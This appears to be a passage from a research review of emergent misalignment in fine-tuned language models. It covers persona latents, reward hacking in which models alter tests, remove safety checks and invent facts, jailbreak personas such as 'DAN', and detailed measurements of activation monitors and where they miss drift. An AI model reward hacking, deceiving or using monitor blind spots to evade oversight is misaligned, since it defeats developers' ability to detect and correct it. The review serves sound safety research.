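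Reinforcement learning made copies of o3-mini without safety training substantially more misaligned than the ordinary model, whereas supervised fine-tuning affected GPT-4o about equally with or without safety training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. If it hardly ever produces malicious answers, the grader has few to reward.

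Many developers have accidentally rewarded models for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check the model's code. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training because its grader did not catch altered tests. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 written examples of such cheating.

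Both models scored 0% on the standard misalignment questions but behaved worse on other tests. They were more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events that happened after its training data ended. Training on cheating had made the models more deceptive, but a developer who asked only the standard questions would have found nothing wrong.

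### Why a character comes along with the task

Wang and colleagues propose that a model already knows various characters from pretraining, some of them malicious, and that supervised fine-tuning strengthens anything that makes the training answers more probable. When those answers are wrong, this includes malicious or careless characters. Such a character also has opinions about women, money and power, so a model trained on bad car advice picks up those opinions too.

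A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's behaviour is a mixture of two characters, a helpful adviser and a malicious one, and that each training example shifts the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

new odds of malicious = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

Suppose the malicious character starts with a 1% share and gives wrong answers 60% of the time, while the helpful character gives them 1% of the time. Each wrong answer in the training data then multiplies the malicious character's odds by 60, so the first raises its share from 1% to about 38% and the second raises it to about 97%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by about 0.4, which lowers the share. With these invented numbers, the malicious character's share approaches 100% in the long run if wrong answers make up more than about 18% of the data.

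The same arithmetic explains the result of the teaching control in the insecure-code experiment. If a teacher asks for insecure code, both characters will probably supply it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The arithmetic could also help explain why it took a higher dose of insecure code than of bad health advice to change the model. Well-meaning programmers often leave security holes by accident, so insecure code is weaker evidence of malice than bad health advice is. If the helpful character gave wrong answers 20% of the time in the example, the threshold would rise from 18% to 39%. This is only a possible explanation for the higher dose, because the code data came from a different process.

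Real training does not apply Bayes' rule, and the calculation leaves out a third character who would fit the training data just as well, one who gives bad car advice but is otherwise kind and honest. The persona account holds only if this character is rarer in pretraining or harder for the model to learn. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread partially, which suggests that models often end up somewhere between this character and a broadly harmful one.

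The toxic persona latent is some of the best evidence for the account, because it came from pretraining data and could produce or suppress misalignment. Different datasets also activated different combinations of latents. These combinations partly predicted how the models behaved, although no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single latent's. The training data seem to strengthen a blend of characters, so "the bad persona" is a simplification.

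The written reasoning of reasoning models is another kind of evidence. Before o3-mini was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" and "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak). Models rewarded for correct answers mentioned such characters on far fewer prompts. The rewards were only scores, so the names almost certainly came from o3-mini's earlier training. Written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the evidence from the latents.

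The account may not apply to every training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. When they used low-rank adapters, the change in the model's activations pointed towards the misaligned persona. The match weakened as they raised the rank, and reversed when they adjusted all the weights on the same data. This would be a serious limit, since most experiments on drift use adapters. However, Drake's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) covers only one family of models and in places relies on a single training run.

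### From web text to a misaligned assistant

If misaligned characters come from pretraining, it should be possible to find the kind of text they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and, for comparison, on harmless answers about the same subject. Models trained on the harmful answers gave misaligned responses to the eight standard questions 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on the harmless answers almost never did.

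Vetter and colleagues compared the latents of each pair of models. Most of the latents that changed were unrelated to character and reflected things like the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, and those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant had become less active. They chose about 30 latents per model and steered with each.

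About a fifth of these latents could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, normally responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning that model. The best latent in Gemma 2 9B also had a stronger effect than fine-tuning (35% vs. 28%). But in Llama and Qwen, the best single latent did not reach the highest rate from fine-tuning (25% vs. 27% in Llama and 16% vs. 27% in Qwen), which again suggests that fine-tuning changes several things at once.

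Strong steering with any latent might damage a model, so the team also steered each model with 50 latents picked at random from the same list of those that had changed most. These almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Choosing latents by their meaning clearly helped, although most of the chosen ones did not work.

Vetter and colleagues searched for sources in a million web documents from a public pretraining collection, because the models' developers have not released their actual training data. For 23 of the latents, they ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the latent. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm latents responded to mockery on almost any subject, particularly in blogs and opinion posts.

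Such documents might be enough to make a model misaligned, and the team tested this by fine-tuning on them. For three latents, they selected 1,000 documents that scored highly for misaligned content and had a model write a user request that each document could answer. They then prepared the replies in two ways:

- GPT-4o-mini removed leftover web formatting but kept the human author's content and tone.
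- GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration and wrote a new request and reply.

The human-written replies did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. The newly written pairs produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with fewer than 10% incoherent. They also caused misalignment when the researchers trained one model on documents found with another model's latent.

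The content of the documents still mattered. When GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs from randomly chosen documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the selected documents. Across all models and settings, the selected documents multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by 2.3 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5).

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the topic of the text is not enough to change a model's character, and that the request-and-reply format or the style of model-written text also matters. The format alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the human-written replies also had matching requests but didn't read like an assistant's. One interpretation the team offers is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role, which training on a stranger's blog post may not do. Harmful answers written by people in the style of an assistant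 would help settle the question, but the team had none.

The result fits what Wang and colleagues found when they trained GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code from public projects and bad answers to mathematics questions. The trained models gave some misaligned answers, but also incoherent ones. Among checkpoints that were still coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every human dataset. Training on human errors may therefore be less dangerous than training on errors that a model writes on request. Developers should not rely on this too much, because a growing share of training data comes from models.

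### Lost safeguards or a stronger villain

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues for the rival reading that Kaplan adopts, in which harmful fine-tuning mostly erodes earlier training. He compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the base model, the finished assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a reply that began with a wish to kill dangerous humans. The finished assistant assigned it a very low probability, while the base model and the insecure-code model assigned it similar, much higher probabilities. After "I wish I could", the finished assistant strongly favoured "help", while the other two spread probability across more options, including "control" and "erase".

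Giordani also compared the insecure-code data with the teaching version of the same code. He calculated each example's gradient, which is the direction training on it would push the weights. Gradients from the same dataset tended to be similar, and gradients from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed. So the user's stated purpose changes what the model learns from the same code.

Neither finding is strong evidence against the persona account, though. A base model can imitate villains, so it should assign a villain's reply a fairly high probability, and so should a model that had taken on a villain's character. The user's purpose should also matter if the persona account is right. Giordani does not claim to have proved the cause.

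Models without safety training provide a better test, and they suggest that misalignment does not come only from losing safeguards. If it did, a GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse should already be broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that such a model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. About half of those answers recommended suicide to someone with an ordinary problem. The model became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Betley and colleagues also saw emergent misalignment in a raw base model, which had no assistant training to lose.

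Erosion of the assistant character probably plays a part. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, the same fine-tuning strengthened the jailbreak latents and weakened those for refusal and for being an assistant. Restoring one of the weakened latents could undo much of the damage. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, steering with a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. It is not obvious why this should work if fine-tuning had only made the villain character stronger. Fine-tuning may weaken the assistant and strengthen other characters at the same time, with the balance depending on the data.

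Features may also change their meaning during fine-tuning. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to refuse harmful requests. They found that some features already present in the base model began to activate on harmful instructions when it became a chat model. Interventions on these features showed that they helped produce refusals.

This agrees with the persona account that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built. But it also means a feature might have a different role after fine-tuning, so a label based on pretraining text could be out of date. Galichin and colleagues studied refusal, not emergent misalignment, and the steering experiments suggest that the toxic persona latent kept its role. It would still be sensible to check what activates a feature in the fine-tuned model before trusting its old label.

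Another explanation is geometric and does not involve characters. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and strengthening one feature can also strengthen those close to it. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues, who found that data were more likely to cause emergent misalignment when their features lay close to toxic ones. The two explanations may be compatible. If pretraining places a villain's traits close together, overlapping features and a shared character could be two descriptions of the same thing.

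### Changes from harmless data

Models can also change character when the training data contain no errors. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training on warm replies made models less accurate. According to Vetter and colleagues, Woodruff found emergent misalignment after training on purely aesthetic preferences, and Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could amplify misalignment even with harmless rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study by Cloud and colleagues in which a model picked up another model's traits by training on number sequences the other model had written. This effect is hard to explain as an inference about character, because a person reading the numbers would learn nothing about the model that wrote them.

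Good traits can spread too. Mukherjee and colleagues mention work by Joshi and colleagues in which training a model to be truthful made it more accurate on subjects outside the training data. Training on a few hundred correct examples can also reverse emergent misalignment.

The starting model matters as well as the data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on ordinary human datasets, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% to as much as three times that. The bad answers were mostly of the same few kinds as before. The harmless data had amplified an existing fault, so a developer needs to know about a model's problems before fine-tuning it.

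Advice written by people is a more everyday example. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a model less uniformly reassuring. They collected 8,262 personal situations from Reddit and other advice sites, each with a human reply, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 assistant on 6,610 of them. For Reddit posts, they used the reply with the most votes. Some replies were unkind, but they were real attempts at advice rather than deliberately wrong answers.

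The fine-tuned models varied their approach about as much as people do, but often badly. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they comforted or challenged the person, and whether they did so constructively. In the 199 test cases where the human had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the fine-tuned models' replies were harsh and gave no way forward. In the 698 other cases where the human had been constructively supportive, 27% to 31% of the fine-tuned models' replies gave comfort that bypassed the person's own judgement, compared with 12.5% for the original model. 178 people with experience of giving advice also ranked the replies, and they put each fine-tuned model above the original only about a quarter of the time.

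The models' traits had shifted as well. Kumar and colleagues ran the new replies through the original model and projected its activations onto seven trait directions. For the model trained only on the human replies, the projections rose by 2.4 standard deviations for impoliteness, 2.1 for apathy, 1.6 for humour and 1.5 for evil. These results are compatible with the other experiments on human text, where coherent models rarely became misaligned, because those experiments counted malicious answers to general questions, and a reply can be rude and unsympathetic without being malicious.

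Much of the shift seems to have come from the human wording rather than the change of approach. In another version, the model wrote several replies to each situation, some with guidance based on the human reply. The researchers then trained it on the reply that came closest to the human's approach. This model challenged people more often when they needed it, but stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the original model on every trait.

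Whether that second model really kept its character depends on which model reads the text. If *a*₀ and *a*ₖ are the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models, there are two changes to measure:

change in the text = *a*₀(new replies) − *a*₀(old replies)

change in the model = *a*ₖ(new replies) − *a*₀(new replies)

The trait scores above use the first measure. On the Assistant Axis, the second model was only 0.06 standard deviations further from the Assistant than the original by the first measure, but 0.63 further by the second. Whether the model seems to have barely moved or shifted substantially therefore depends on the measure used. For the models trained on human replies, the change in the text alone was between 0.48 and 0.54.

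Both figures are correct. The first shows that the original model represented the new replies much like the usual assistant's. The second shows that the fine-tuned model represented the same words differently, though not necessarily that its character had changed. Kumar and colleagues caution that training can change how a model's activations encode information, which would move the projection without any change in the trait. Reports of drift based on activations should therefore state which model processed the text, and preferably give both figures.

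## Can drift be caught while a model is still training?

Even data that looks harmless can change a model's character, so a developer who has checked the dataset may still want to check the model during training. One way is to pause at every checkpoint, ask the model a set of questions and have a judge grade the answers. This is slow and takes a lot of compute if there are many checkpoints. Recording activations takes much less because the model only has to process the prompts, without writing answers. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor of this kind from their seven trait directions.

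### From drift scores to an alarm

Every ten training steps, the monitor runs the 115 neutral prompts through the model and computes its drift along each of the seven directions. This profile of seven numbers might show a fall in honesty and harmlessness and a rise in power-seeking. The profile does not directly measure how badly the model would behave. To learn how drift relates to behaviour, Nghiem and colleagues needed profiles from models whose behaviour they had also tested.

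They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using low-rank adapters and 1,000 examples per run. Each model was trained three times on each of four datasets:

- insecure code from the original experiment
- mostly harmless requests, plus a few harmful ones that the assistant complies with
- bad medical advice
- school mathematics, as a harmless comparison

The 48 runs produced 624 checkpoints. At each one, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The team excluded code, refusals and incoherent text, then counted any remaining answer that scored below 30 as misaligned. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned.

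For each model, the team then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drift numbers. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate is above 6%. This fitting step, called calibration, takes the most work. It required 156 checkpoints and more than 11,000 graded answers per model, so it makes most sense for a developer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly.

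A single answer can move a run across the 6% threshold and change its label. If all 72 answers are usable, four bad ones make 5.6% and five make 6.9%. A model with a true rate of 6% would give about four bad answers on average, but two or six would not be unusual. Some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold may therefore be errors in the labels. The choice of judge seems to matter less. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers from the end of 36 later runs, every run stayed on the same side of the threshold.

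### What the monitor caught

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets they had not used for calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. These gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

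Both error rates depend on where the threshold is. A common measure that does not is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one:

AUROC = P(score of a dangerous checkpoint > score of a safe checkpoint)

The monitor scored 0.989, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares it with monitors that use other information, each fitted on the same calibration runs.

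| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Drift along the main shared direction | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the drift, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 sparse autoencoder latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

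Training loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the training answers. Developers already record it, so using it as an alarm would require no extra measurement. But it falls as a model learns its data, whether the data are good or bad, so it unsurprisingly missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints.

The choice of traits mattered. When the team replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones such as formality, humour and warmth, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9%. Three of the original traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) led to the same decisions as the full set, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. But a different three (harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness) missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama. The most useful traits also varied between models, so it is safer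 to keep all seven.

The seven traits do better than the "evil" direction, but the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks from the table's false-alarm column. The team used a random forest for the seven traits but a linear method for "evil", because the linear method had worked best for that direction on the calibration data. With a random forest, the "evil" direction's false alarms fell to 8.4%, but it then missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints.

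Results for the seven traits also depended heavily on the fitting method. The linear method missed 16.6% and gave false alarms on 21.1% of safe checkpoints. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% but gave false alarms on 11.6%. Gradient boosting had ranked the calibration checkpoints slightly better than the random forest (0.916 vs. 0.889), so a developer who chose between them on that basis would have had many more false alarms. The 2.0% figure is therefore probably optimistic for someone who has to choose a method in advance.

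### Why the size of the drift can mislead

A simpler alarm would go off whenever a model had moved far enough from where it started. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether large movements are a sign of harm, using a dataset about extreme sports whose original replies were stories that endorsed reckless behaviour. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o write a second story that took safety seriously. They then trained one copy of each model on the reckless stories and another on the safe ones, with the same prompts and settings, and repeated this three times.

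By the end of training, the models trained on reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, while those trained on safe stories never did so more than 0.5% of the time. But some of the safe models had also drifted a long way, 72% as far as the reckless models in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. An alarm based only on the size of the drift would make these changes look nearly as serious as the dangerous ones.

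The seven-number profile separated the two groups much better. In Llama, the monitor predicted a misalignment rate of 16.3% for the reckless models and 3.4% for the safe ones. Across all checkpoints in this experiment, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and gave false alarms on 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the misses were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints were close to the threshold, with misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%.

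Another pair of runs shows the same problem without the matched design. One Llama model trained on insecure code and another trained on subtle misinformation had moved equally far along the main shared direction of drift, but the first gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. Their seven-trait profiles differed.

### When the calibration no longer fits

The monitor's low error rates came from test runs that were fairly similar to the calibration runs. Two of the three test datasets consisted of bad advice, as did one of the calibration datasets. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

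The monitor failed here because none of Qwen's or Gemma's remaining calibration runs had gone above the 6% threshold. A random forest predicts an average of rates from its calibration data, so if all of those rates are below 6%, it cannot predict more than 6%. The dangerous examples can be about a different subject, though. In a later test, the team calibrated without any advice data but included the reckless sports stories, and the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints, compared with 68% without the stories. A developer therefore has to produce some misaligned models on purpose before the monitor can detect others.

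The monitor's performance also depended on the training method. When the team adjusted all the weights instead of using adapters, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, with no false alarms. It still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.931), but its predicted rates were too low. Drift had built up over about 60 steps with adapters but levelled off within ten with full fine-tuning. Lowering the threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding the right threshold required test labels that a developer would not have.

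The direction of the drift hardly depended on the training method. In every dangerous run, the drift from full fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 with the drift from adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found that the shift reversed when they adjusted all the weights, but they trained a larger model on insecure code, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Still, a reversal does not seem to be a general rule.

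A monitor can fail completely when moved to another model. Nghiem and colleagues applied a random forest fitted on the four smaller models to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibrating it, and it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. The linear method missed 34.5% of them. On Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed no dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. Success on one new model is therefore weak evidence about the next. Calibrating on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%, which is still much worse than the main result.

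The monitor never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when training started. This is partly because drift is defined relative to a reference model, so a model that starts misaligned and stays equally misaligned has not drifted. Recalibration helped only a little. With the threshold anywhere from 5% to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint. Even at 22%, one of its best settings, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and gave 10% false alarms. Developers need to test the reference model's behaviour before they use the model as a baseline.

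Smaller changes can also change which threshold works best. When GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts used to extract the trait directions, the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, although AUROC barely changed (0.984). The monitor still ranked the checkpoints in nearly the right order, but 6% was no longer the best threshold.

Long training runs cause false alarms because harmless drift builds up. The team trained models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. None became dangerous, but an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The team then fitted a separate alarm that also accounted for the number of training steps. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice, and its false-alarm rate on Alpaca was zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma.

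That alarm goes off when the estimated probability of danger is above 50%, and its error rates are sensitive to this threshold. At 40%, Qwen's false-alarm rate would have been 25% instead of zero. At 60%, the alarm would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints. The test used only one harmless and one harmful dataset, so it is hard to know whether 50% would work for other long runs.

It is also somewhat unclear how stable the behaviour itself is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to remove it almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in reply length. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A monitor calibrated on short replies might therefore be less accurate for a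 model trained on long ones.

### Two meanings of "early"

Researchers often describe activation monitoring as an early-warning system. Some of the supporting evidence comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of bad data, and some comes from comparing successive points in one training run. Only the comparison over time shows whether a developer would get advance warning.

The best-known early signal comes from dose experiments by Wang and colleagues. The toxic persona latent rose at a dose of 5% while the misalignment score was still zero, so the latent can detect a smaller dose than the 44 test questions can.

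The experiment does not show that the latent would rise before the answers changed during a single run on very bad data. Each copy of GPT-4o had finished training, and the one trained on 5% bad data was not on its way to becoming misaligned. A model trained entirely on bad advice may pass through a similar state, with a raised latent and normal answers, but this state could last only a few steps and fall between two checkpoints. Researchers would have to measure both the latent and the answers throughout the run to find out.

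The latent also became more active after training on reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on examples of cheating and another on honest solutions. The copy trained on cheating scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on the same prompts its latent was more active than the honest copy's, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. This is evidence that the latent can reveal problems the main test does not cover. The team calls it suggestive evidence of an early warning, but that description fits less well because other tests had already found the deception in the same finished model.

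Monitoring the toxic persona latent alone would not catch every effect of reward hacking. When the team strengthened this latent in the original GPT-4o, the model removed safety checks and invented facts more often, but it did not pretend more often to have used tools it lacked. Strengthening a different latent, which is active on conversations where one character deceives another, did increase that behaviour. The team found this second latent by comparing the reward-hacking model with the original, so it was not on their first list of ten.

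*emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar dose experiment with two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The author mixed good and bad medical advice in different proportions and measured how far the activations turned away from those of a model trained only on good advice. At a dose of 5% bad advice, they turned 28% as far as at the full dose, and at 10%, 45% as far. Judges flagged a meaningful share of the answers only at the full dose, or at 50% once the author had used Claude to search for more revealing questions.

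The author calls these results exploratory. The measure also counts any change in the direction of the activations, whether or not it has to do with character, so some of the 28% might be an ordinary difference between two training runs. Training two models on good advice and comparing them would show how much.

Nghiem and colleagues provide more direct evidence about timing, and it is much less encouraging. For the 24 test runs in which the model became dangerous, they compared the first alarm with the first checkpoint above 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. On average, it came 0.4 steps early. The longest average lead was ten steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama on risky financial advice.

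This is roughly what one should expect from a monitor fitted to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, since a perfect version would go off at the same time as the behaviour. A monitor fitted to predict the rate 20 steps later might give more notice, if the activations contain that information. The checkpoints are also ten steps apart, so any lead shorter than that would not be visible. The result shows that this monitor is not an early-warning system, but it leaves open whether someone could build one.

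A developer who saves checkpoints can go back to an earlier one, so advance notice of drift may matter less than it seems. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by training models on insecure code and checking their answers every five steps. In the runs that led to misalignment, the last safe checkpoint usually came between steps 8 and 24 of 40. By then, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. The approach worked in all four model families they studied, and training on medical data gave a similar pattern.

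They used graded answers to choose the checkpoint, but an alarm that takes little compute and goes off when the behaviour appears could also be used to choose it. The developer would lose only the training since the last save. However, a checkpoint whose answers pass a test may still have changed, since the toxic persona latent can rise while the misalignment score is still zero. It would be sensible to compare the checkpoint's activations with the reference model's before using it.

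*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear early within a single answer, near the start of the model's written reasoning. Detecting them there could help stop a bad answer before the model finishes it, but would not show when in training the tendency developed.

A monitor with a high detection rate can still raise its alarms too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations to predict when a model was about to get stuck repeating itself. On Mistral, the classifiers detected 99% of these failures, but their first alarm usually came after the repetition had begun. On Llama and Apertus, the first alarm came before the repetition in most cases.

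### Detecting a 1% dose

The strongest claim about low doses comes from Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, a method for checking a fine-tuned model without any labelled examples of harm. It runs 10 to 30 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and takes the difference between the two activations at the last token of each prompt. A sparse autoencoder breaks this difference into latents. The method discards those that seem to reflect style and formatting, and rebuilds the difference from the rest. If Δ̂(*x*) is the rebuilt difference for prompt *x*, the score is its squared length:

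*S*(*x*) = ‖Δ̂(*x*)‖²

A model is suspicious if its average score is well above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Parekh tested this by mixing harmful medical advice into harmless medical data. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the AUROC was 1.000 at every dose of harmful advice from 1% to 20%. A comparison method based on written answers detected nothing below 7.5%, even though it exaggerates the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions during text generation, which should bring out rare behaviour.

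The paper describes this as detecting contamination "7.5× earlier". As with the toxic persona latent, the comparison is between doses, so the method is more sensitive but doesn't necessarily detect contamination earlier in training. Even the gap in sensitivity is uncertain, because the test of written answers used only 30 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers 3% of the time would have a 40% chance of giving none in 30 attempts.

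*CANARY* includes a control for harmless changes. When Parekh replaced the harmful medical advice with data showing a harmless legal persona or with random tokens, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the score does not respond to every small change in the data. However, the harmless material never made up more than 20% of the training set. Nghiem and colleagues found large harmless drift when all the training data came from a new source, so *CANARY* would also need testing under those conditions.

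The gap in scores between contaminated and clean models barely grew with the dose of contaminated data, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. If contamination causes this shift in scores, a larger dose should normally cause a larger shift, and Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable dose assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the dose. The score may level off at a very low dose, or it may partly reflect some other difference between the two groups of models.

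The results for other models are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports perfect detection at 1% across four architectures, but in the main text, three of the four reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 at a dose of 5%. For one of them, SmolLM2, the paper's own formula gives a detection limit of about 4.5%. The finding is promising, but it needs to be repeated on larger models before developers rely on it to detect a 1% dose.

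### False alarms when danger is rare

Nearly half the checkpoints in Nghiem and colleagues' main test were dangerous, because the team had chosen datasets likely to cause misalignment. Most companies do not train on harmful advice, so dangerous checkpoints should be much rarer in practice. A much larger share of alarms would then be false, even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 checkpoints and 20 of them are dangerous. With 1.8% missed and 2.0% false alarms, the expected numbers are:

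true alarms = 20 × 0.982 ≈ 20

false alarms = 980 × 0.020 ≈ 20

Only about half of the alarms would be correct, compared with 98% (213 of 218) in the original test. By the same calculation, the "evil" direction would give about 19 true alarms and 250 false ones, and training loss would give about 11 true and 156 false.

These numbers are uncertain because the 2.0% comes from only five false alarms. The 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, or 4 to 43 false alarms in the example. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are equally likely in every run, which may be too pessimistic. All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous, so a developer would probably have wanted them.

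The 12 runs that stayed safe throughout had no false alarms, but they all used the number sequences, which barely changed the models. They are a poor guide to a company's ordinary fine-tuning, where the model may change a great deal for good reasons. The safe sports stories are a better guide, and none of the 12 models trained on them set off the alarm at its final checkpoint. Estimating the false-alarm rate in practice would take many more harmless runs on more kinds of data.

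An alarm that is right half the time can still save a lot of work. In the example, the company would grade answers from about 40 checkpoints instead of 1,000 and still examine nearly all of the dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor this way, to trigger behavioural tests. Those tests must be precise enough to tell true alarms from false ones, and 72 answers may not be enough for a model close to the threshold.

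## Do a model's answers show the drift that its internal readings show?

An alarm based on activations shows a developer which checkpoints to examine, but someone still has to test how the model behaves. Outsiders rely entirely on such tests because they cannot record a closed model's activations. Kaplan measured the same fine-tuned models through both their answers and their activations, and for one of his two models the two methods gave sharply different results.

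### Measuring drift from answers alone

The basic method is to put the same questions to a fine-tuned model and a reference model, several times each, and have one judge score all the answers. Kaplan uses three sets of questions:

- Self-interest: 30 questions about whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require.
- Oversight: 30 questions about whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
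- Harmful requests: 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, which the model should refuse.

Each self-interest and oversight question comes in six wordings, and the model answers each wording twice. Llama 3.3 70B sorts the answers into categories. On self-interest, for example, a model can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. In a check of 60 answers, Llama's labels matched the reviewers' labels on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. However, one of the two reviewers was an AI model, and it labelled far more of the answers than the other reviewer, Kaplan.

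If *a*ᵢ(*M*) is the share of aligned answers that model *M* gives to question *i*, the drift over *n* questions is

drift = (1/*n*) · Σ [*a*ᵢ(*M*ₖ) − *a*ᵢ(*M*₀)]

This is a paired comparison. A question that every model answers badly lowers both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference.

Pairing also makes the result less dependent on the judge. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Changes in the rate are more stable than the rate itself. When *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the cut-off for about 509,000 scored answers, the direction of the before-and-after change stayed the same in more than 96% of comparisons.

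For this reason, Kaplan argues that a judge does not have to be more capable than the model it scores, since its errors cancel if they are the same for both versions. This is only partly right, because a judge that misses some bad answers will get the direction of the change right but underestimate its size. Kaplan's judge for medical advice recognised only 77% of known harmful answers, so a real increase of 50 percentage points would appear as about 39. Fine-tuning might also change the style of the answers, which could change how often the judge makes mistakes.

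### How small a drift the test can detect

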